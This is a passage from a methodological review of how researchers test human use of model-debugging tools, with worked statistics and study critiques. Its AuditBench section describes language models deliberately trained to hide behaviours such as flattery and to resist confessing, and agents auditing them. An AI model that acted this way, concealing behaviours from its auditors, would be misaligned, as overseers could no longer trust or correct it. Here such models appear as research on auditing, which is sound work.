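On PAWS, a separate set of question pairs with scrambled words, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with AdaTest's examples but fell to 32.9% with CheckList's. Accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell slightly with both, from 91.9% to about 91%.

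Repeating the cycle seems to have been important. Models trained only on the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to get worse on other topics, although those examples were more varied than CheckList's. CheckList's results were similarly poor with up to 500 examples per topic, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain them either.

However, "broke none" refers only to topics in the test suite. Khani and Ribeiro looked for damage more directly. They took a concept that AdaTest had supposedly fixed, added the training data for a second concept, and labelled 50 new sentence pairs on which the models before and after the addition disagreed. With AdaTest's data, the addition had broken 24 and fixed two; with data from their own tool, CoDev, it had broken seven and fixed five. For another pair of concepts, AdaTest's data broke 18 and fixed 18. These counts show that a fixed set of tests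 can miss damage, but they aren't error rates, because the researchers labelled only disagreements.

### Four hours with a product team

Ribeiro and Lundberg also worked with a team at a large software company whose model detected tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had already used CheckList to find failures and GPT-3 to write training data for fixing them. Two members searched for failures with AdaTest for an hour, and one then spent about three hours repairing them.

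The researchers scored the models on two new datasets using F1, which combines the share of real tasks a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Training data | F1, dataset 1 | F1, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's earlier GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The rise from about 66 to 77 is therefore the difference between two attempts at repair. That makes it more impressive, because the team had worked hard on the earlier attempt and had used the same language model. But the team also knew much more about the model's weaknesses by the time it tried AdaTest, and no other team repeated the work without AdaTest.

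The new repairs also caused failures at first. After the model learned to recognise "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, it began to flag "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too. The team member found and fixed this in the next round. The team concluded that its earlier GPT-3 examples had almost certainly taught the model similar shortcuts.

### The examples or the words

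These experiments show that developers can fix failures that people find with a tool by retraining the model. The models learned from labelled examples, so the experiments don't show that anyone's written hypothesis contributed to the repair. If somebody had renamed the folder "lemon tea with lemon" to "folder 7" after the AdaVision session, retraining on its photographs would have produced the same model.

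Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, tested a method that learns from the words. They showed 26 non-experts photographs that a classifier had got right and wrong, and asked them to complete a sentence about what the wrong ones contained. CLIP then split the training photographs of that class into those that matched the phrase, *D*₊, and those that didn't, *D*₋. The researchers retrained the classifier's last layer to minimise

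$$\max\big(L(D_+),\,L(D_-)\big)$$

where *L* is the average loss. The model can lower this figure only by improving on whichever set it handles worse, so it has less reason to rely on the feature that separates them.

On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy on the worst group averaged 69.8% after the repair, compared with 63.4% after ordinary training, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The results were much better on CelebA, where the model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 31.1% to about 84%, and overall accuracy fell by only two points. Some of that gain didn't depend on describing the failure, since balancing the two classes alone raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%.

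These averages use each participant's best phrase, which the researchers chose by comparing the retrained models' accuracy on the worst group. The method is meant to avoid the need for group labels, but a developer without them couldn't make that choice. The best phrases included "forest" and "water", which describe the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but also "red" and "smiles". Retraining with arbitrary phrases and choosing the best one the same way would show how much of the gain came from a correct diagnosis.

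*VISLIX* (2025) more directly compares words and images as ways to choose extra training data. Three experts in driver-assistance systems identified eight slices on which a person detector performed poorly. The researchers then trained the detector further on photographs that either resembled the images in those slices or matched the slices' descriptions. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 75.4 to 78.8 with photographs chosen by image and to 78.5 with those chosen by description, while further training on the original data lowered it to 72.7.

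The words therefore worked about as well as the images, but a language model wrote the descriptions, which the experts could edit. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same photographs in which the experts had found the slices, and they didn't try retraining on randomly chosen slices.

Automated experiments have compared data chosen to match failure slices with randomly selected data. In *HiBug2*, new training data from the worst slices improved three vision models more than random data did. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports a similar advantage for collecting photographs that match a slice's description, such as photographs of blond men. Neither experiment tested whether a person could work out what to collect.

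### Comparing teams by the models they repair

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would test the whole process, from looking at a slice to repairing the model. Researchers would give several teams the same model and randomly assign each team one of three starting points:

- slices from a discovery algorithm
- the same number of randomly chosen errors
- no errors at all, only the model and its overall accuracy

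Every team would have the same amount of time, the same budget for collecting and labelling data, and the same retraining procedure. Each team would write down its hypotheses before spending the budget.

The researchers would then score each model on the groups its team had named. A team could win on that test alone by choosing a failure that was easy to fix, so the researchers would also need to test every model on a common set of weak groups that no team had seen, and on groups where the original model did well. They could weight these groups the way practitioners rank failures, by how many users are affected and how much harm is caused.

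If the teams given slices produced better models than those given random errors, the grouping would have helped. If the two did equally well and both beat the teams given no errors, looking at errors would have helped, but the algorithm would have added nothing. To test how useful the written hypotheses are on their own, more teams could receive only the hypotheses that others had written, without any images, and collect their own examples.

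The closest precedent with human participants is *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either trying to fool one of two models or working without a model. They then trained new models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

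Training on questions written to fool a model usually helped with other questions of that kind but usually hurt performance on 12 other datasets. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports a more favourable result, in which such training also helped with unfamiliar subjects and only slightly reduced performance on standard ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that training only on the questions that had fooled BERT could hurt performance. A RoBERTa model trained this way answered 41.4% of the original test questions exactly right, compared with 50.6% for one trained on a random selection of the same workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The difference disappeared when the researchers added the original training data, so a team that retrains on failures alone could harm its model unnecessarily. But the workers weren't debugging the model, since they didn't see slices, write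 hypotheses or decide what to fix.

Recent studies of AI agents come closer in design and suggest that the teams given no errors would be hard to outperform. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs for tasks such as playing arcade games, then changed the environment so that the programs failed. When they called the agents back, repairs succeeded about as often with no information as with an alert or a report. The agents could run the programs and investigate, as a capable human team could.

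The Darwin Gödel Machine picked at random which failure to show before each edit, which let Rong He's analysis test whether seeing a failure helped to fix it. There was no sign that it did. In 145 edits, the agents repaired the failure that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and their other failures 11.6% of the time. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, feedback about a particular failure raised the repair rate for that failure by 20 percentage points compared with feedback about another failure in the same category. But repairing the targeted failure didn't reliably improve accuracy on held-out questions.

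An experiment with teams would also need an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. Suppose an assistant answers any question correctly 70% of the time, at random. It would fail about 30 of 100 questions on a first run, then answer about 21 of those 30 correctly on a second run without any repair. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes an AI system that answers supercomputer users' questions, allows for this by comparing the repaired system with a second run of the unchanged one.

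In one of its tests, the results also changed on control questions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether their new instruction had worked or whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. They say they would need a placebo prompt to separate the two. For a team that retrains a classifier, the equivalent is a copy trained on the same amount of generic data, as in the AdaVision experiment.

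## Choosing participants, baselines and statistics

Students are the easiest participants to recruit, and they are good enough for some questions. Johnson and colleagues looked for people with machine-learning experience because most slice discovery tools are meant for developers, and computer science students can reasonably stand in for junior developers. Newer studies also rely on students. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 student volunteers, most of whom frequently used language models in their work.

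A study with students can show that people with basic training can use a tool, but not what the tool would add for an engineer who has worked on the same model for a year and already knows many of its failures. If the task needs specialist knowledge, as reading chest X-rays does, the participants need it too.

Participants' experience can matter a lot. Balayn and colleagues grouped their 18 practitioners by how long they had built computer vision models, and the more experienced ones generally found more bugs. Those without such experience who found at most one bug didn't know where to start. But the published plots leave out three of the seven most experienced people, who each found at most one bug because they didn't want to debug in the way the tool was designed for. Leaving them out makes experience look more useful than it was. The results should include such people, because developers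 who won't work that way get little from the tool.

Excluding participants can also undo random assignment. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) recruited 76 people to edit summaries and kept 30. They dropped 46, including 18 who finished in under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. One condition lost more people than the others, possibly because its software loaded more slowly, so the people who remained in it may have been unusually patient. The paper also reports results under looser exclusion rules, which led to much the same conclusions. The safest approach is to set the rules in advance and report results under both strict and looser versions.

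### Natural or planted errors

Because Johnson and colleagues studied natural errors, they couldn't count the failures that participants missed. Researchers who plant a failure know the correct answer, so they can count both misses and false alarms.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same feature to other images and measured how often the model switched its answer to that class. Flawed models switched more than 85% of the time, and sound models less than 10%.

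They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
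|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had no warning, since those people never clearly rejected the flawed model. This is slightly too harsh, because unwarned people who saw explanations gave the flawed model a 3 instead of a 4, a statistically significant difference. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so they may have been more suspicious of any model. Readers can only see this because the study included a sound model.

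Johnson and colleagues told participants that each slice was meant to reveal a model weakness, so their results apply to people who are already looking for one. Someone viewing the same photographs for another reason might not notice a weakness.

The main drawback of planted errors is that they may be easier to find, or stranger, than real ones. For example, Balayn and colleagues made sure cacti appeared in all the training photographs of gila woodpeckers and in no others. Real data rarely has such a perfect pattern.

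How researchers plant a flaw can also determine which tool looks best. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and had an AI agent search for them. One tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A study that used only models trained on documents would have greatly overrated the tool.

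A study that uses a planted behaviour as the known answer needs to check that the model actually shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and required each to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so a participant who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

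A compromise is to have experts list a model's natural failures first, as *GH-ESD* did. These failures are realistic, but the list contains only what the experts noticed, so researchers need to check any new finding separately before marking it wrong.

### What to compare the tool with

The baseline determines what a win for the tool means.

| Baseline | What a win for the tool would show |
|---|---|
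| No tool and no errors to look at | Seeing errors, or having any help at all, is useful |
| Randomly chosen errors | The algorithm's selection is more useful than a random one |
| Random errors and successes, in the same proportions as the slices | Grouping similar items is useful |
| A rival tool, or the same tool without one feature | The new tool or the feature is useful |

Johnson and colleagues used random errors as a baseline, but some of the algorithms' slices also included correct detections. A baseline with the same mix of errors and correct detections would show whether the grouping itself helped. When the baseline is a rival tool, participants also need equal time and practice with both tools, or the study may partly measure how familiar they were with each.

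### Same people or different people

When the same people use both tools, differences in skill largely cancel out. Suppose scores with each tool have a standard deviation of σ, and a person's two scores have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average difference between the tools is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{ with } n \text{ different people per tool,}\qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}\ \text{ with the same } n \text{ people using both}$$

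If *r* is 0.5, 20 people who each use both tools give as precise a comparison as 80 people who each use only one. Needing a quarter as many people helps a lot when the participants are busy engineers.

But people who use both tools carry over what they learn from the first. Someone who discovers with the first tool that a detector misses snowy signs will still know this when they use the second. Giving each tool a different object or topic helps, and so does randomizing the order. The main AdaTest study with non-experts did not randomize it. Neither step solves the problem if people learn much more from one tool than from the other. Researchers testing lessons or warnings need separate groups, because participants can't deliberately forget what they were told.

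Johnson and colleagues showed each participant slices from all three sources in random order, with a different object for each source. One participant might have seen Domino's slices of giraffes, PlaneSpot's slices of trains and random errors on broccoli. If this participant did best with Domino, the reason could be that giraffes are easier to describe than broccoli. Every object appeared equally often with every source, so the comparison is fair on average, but not for a single participant.

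"Blinding" has two meanings in these studies. Johnson and colleagues hid which algorithm had produced a slice from both the participants and the people who scored the hypotheses. Adebayo and colleagues called participants "blinded" if they had not been warned about shortcuts. Researchers can't hide which interactive tool participants are using, but they can give the tools neutral names and avoid mentioning which one they built. They can almost always hide the condition from the scorers, whose judgements may decide the result.

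### What a correlation of 0.06 rules out

Johnson and colleagues predicted that coherence would not be linked to correctness, and they took the near-zero rank correlation (0.06, p = 0.60) as support. But a high p-value only means that the study didn't detect a link, and a study that is too small will usually miss a link even if one exists.

A confidence interval is more informative. The usual approximation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back. For 85 hypotheses,

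$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.06)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{85-3}}=0.06\pm0.22$$

which gives a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.27. This rules out a strong link between coherence and correctness, but not a weak one.

Even a weak correlation between coherence and correctness could be useful. If the correlation were 0.27 and the chance of being correct rose steadily with coherence, the more coherent half of the hypotheses would be correct about 72% of the time and the other half about 50%. An engineer with time to test only half of them could then choose the more coherent ones.

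### Why 136 hypotheses are not 136 observations

Johnson and colleagues tested correctness for significance as if the 136 testable hypotheses were independent, but only 15 people produced those hypotheses. A careful participant may get more hypotheses right than a hurried one, so a tenth hypothesis from the same person adds less information than a first one from someone new.

The design effect measures how much less. If each person contributes *m* hypotheses, and the correlation between the outcomes of two hypotheses from the same person is ρ, then

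$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \text{effective sample size}=\frac{\text{number of hypotheses}}{\text{design effect}}$$

The participants contributed about nine testable hypotheses each. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, and the 136 hypotheses would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones. Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct, and the 95% interval for that share would widen from about 43–60% to 40–63%. The true ρ is unknown because the paper doesn't report results for each participant.

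Asking each person for more hypotheses would help only up to a point. With 15 people and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 15 / 0.1 = 150, however many slices each person describes. Recruiting more people raises this limit.

When comparing the algorithms, differences between slices matter more than differences between people, because everyone saw slices from all three sources. Each source contributed only 20 slices, and three people described each slice. If a slice's photographs were misleading, all three could be wrong for the same reason.

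In a rough worst case, all hypotheses about a slice are right or wrong together, which leaves at most 20 observations per source. Domino's lead over random errors would still be 37 points, with a standard error of about 15, so chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01). The result is therefore fairly safe for these five objects, but the data can't show how much it would vary with other objects.

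The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, which includes an effect for each person and each slice:

$$\log\frac{P_{ps}}{1-P_{ps}}=\beta_{\text{source}}+u_p+v_s$$

*P* is the probability that person *p* names a real failure after seeing slice *s*. The researcher wants to estimate β, the average effect of the slice's source. The *u* and *v* terms allow some people to be better at the task and some slices to be easier. The slice term is easy to forget. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1973 argument that researchers should treat experimental materials as a sample too, because they usually want their conclusions to apply to other materials of the same kind.

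The study by Johnson and colleagues was also too small to settle whether PlaneSpot helps. It had between 41 and 51 testable hypotheses from each source. A study would need about 200 from each, even if they were all independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between PlaneSpot's 49% and the baseline's 35%.

Simple arithmetic can also help trace reporting errors. For example, the group sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 138 instead of 136. The appendix lists 44 hypotheses for PlaneSpot, but the published 49% can't come from 44 hypotheses, since 21 correct would be 48% and 22 would be 50%. The published percentages fit 41 hypotheses for PlaneSpot and 44 for Domino. The error is too small to change any conclusion.

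### Whether a language model can stand in for participants

A researcher who needs 200 hypotheses per condition might consider using a language model instead of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models as substitutes for the participants in five published studies of AI explanations. The average rank correlation between how people and models ranked the explanations was 0.65.

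In the one study of the five that is close to the work of repairing a model, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data with help from one of three dashboards. The rankings from the 14 models that simulated this study had an average correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking. That is less impressive than it sounds, because three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human ranking. Twelve of the 14 models reached 0.5, which is better than guessing, but only six got the order right. Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.5, although it had matched the human ranking exactly in two of the other studies. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such simulations to complement user studies, not replace them.

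Simulated participants may also show effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues describe a large replication project in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that a tool helps people. The models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, so they would probably understate how often three people interpret the same slice differently.

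*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in conversations with a customer-service agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and rated the agent too favourably. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best scored 76.0, against 92.7 for people compared with each other, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gröner and Chiou also got different results from people than from participants simulated with GPT-4o, an older model. Two methods of adapting summaries to the reader soon beat the baseline with simulated participants, but only one method improved over time with people, and that improvement may have been due to tired participants making fewer changes.

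There are two better uses for simulation. One is to test a study's materials before people see them, as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes. If a model misreads "describe the slice", for example, the instruction may be ambiguous. The other is to correct a large simulated sample with a smaller human one. Suppose simulated participants answer correctly on 70% of 1,000 slices. On a random 100 of the 1,000, they answer correctly on 68% and people on 55%. The corrected estimate for people is 70 − (68 − 55) = 57%. This can be more precise than an estimate from the human answers alone, but only if the simulated answers track the human ones closely enough.

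A further problem for slice discovery is that a language model describing a slice does what automatic captioning tools already do. Testing its descriptions shows whether software can interpret slices, which is worth knowing, but not whether practitioners can use them.

### Whether results from older models still apply

Johnson and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, and AdaTest used GPT-3 to write its tests. Results such as Domino's 73% or AdaTest's fivefold advantage are specific to the models and tasks studied. A newer language model would probably write better tests, but a newer model under test would also fail less often, so it is hard to predict whether AdaTest's advantage would grow or shrink.

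The warning that a slice can make an ordinary group look bad should still apply to newer models, since it doesn't depend on which model the algorithm searches. People probably also look for examples that confirm their ideas regardless of the model's age.

Validation requires more examples as models improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model fails on 50% of one group and 30% of another, a researcher needs about 90 examples from each. If the failure rates are 5% and 1%, the number rises to about 280, even though the model now fails five times as often on the first group. The 15 to 40 matching photographs that Johnson and colleagues used would be far too few.

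Failures have also become harder to show in a grid of photographs. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists types of failure that researchers found by hand in three models that answer questions about images. These failures include miscounting objects, confusing left and right, and giving one object's colour to another. They depend on the question as well as the picture, so participants would need to see the picture, the question and the model's answer.

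A new study could also give the same tool to an AI agent, to find out what the person adds. The agents in AuditBench underused helpful tools, struggled to separate evidence from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well by themselves often didn't help the agent, so agents, like people, can fail to get from a tool's output to a correct conclusion.

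### A checklist for reading a study

- **Participants:** Would people like these use the tool at work? How many did the researchers exclude, and why?
- **Errors:** Were they natural or planted? If planted, did the researchers confirm that the model had the flaw, and include a model without it?
- **Baseline:** Did people have equal time and practice with it, and a similar mix of errors and successes?
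- **Order and blinding:** Did the order vary? Did the scorers know which condition an answer came from?
- **Validation:** Did anyone test the hypotheses on new examples, and how many went untested?
- **Sample size:** How many people and slices were there, as well as hypotheses? Does the analysis allow for both?
- **Null results:** Does "no significant difference" come with an interval narrow enough to matter?
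- **Model:** Which model was it, from what year, and how often did it fail?
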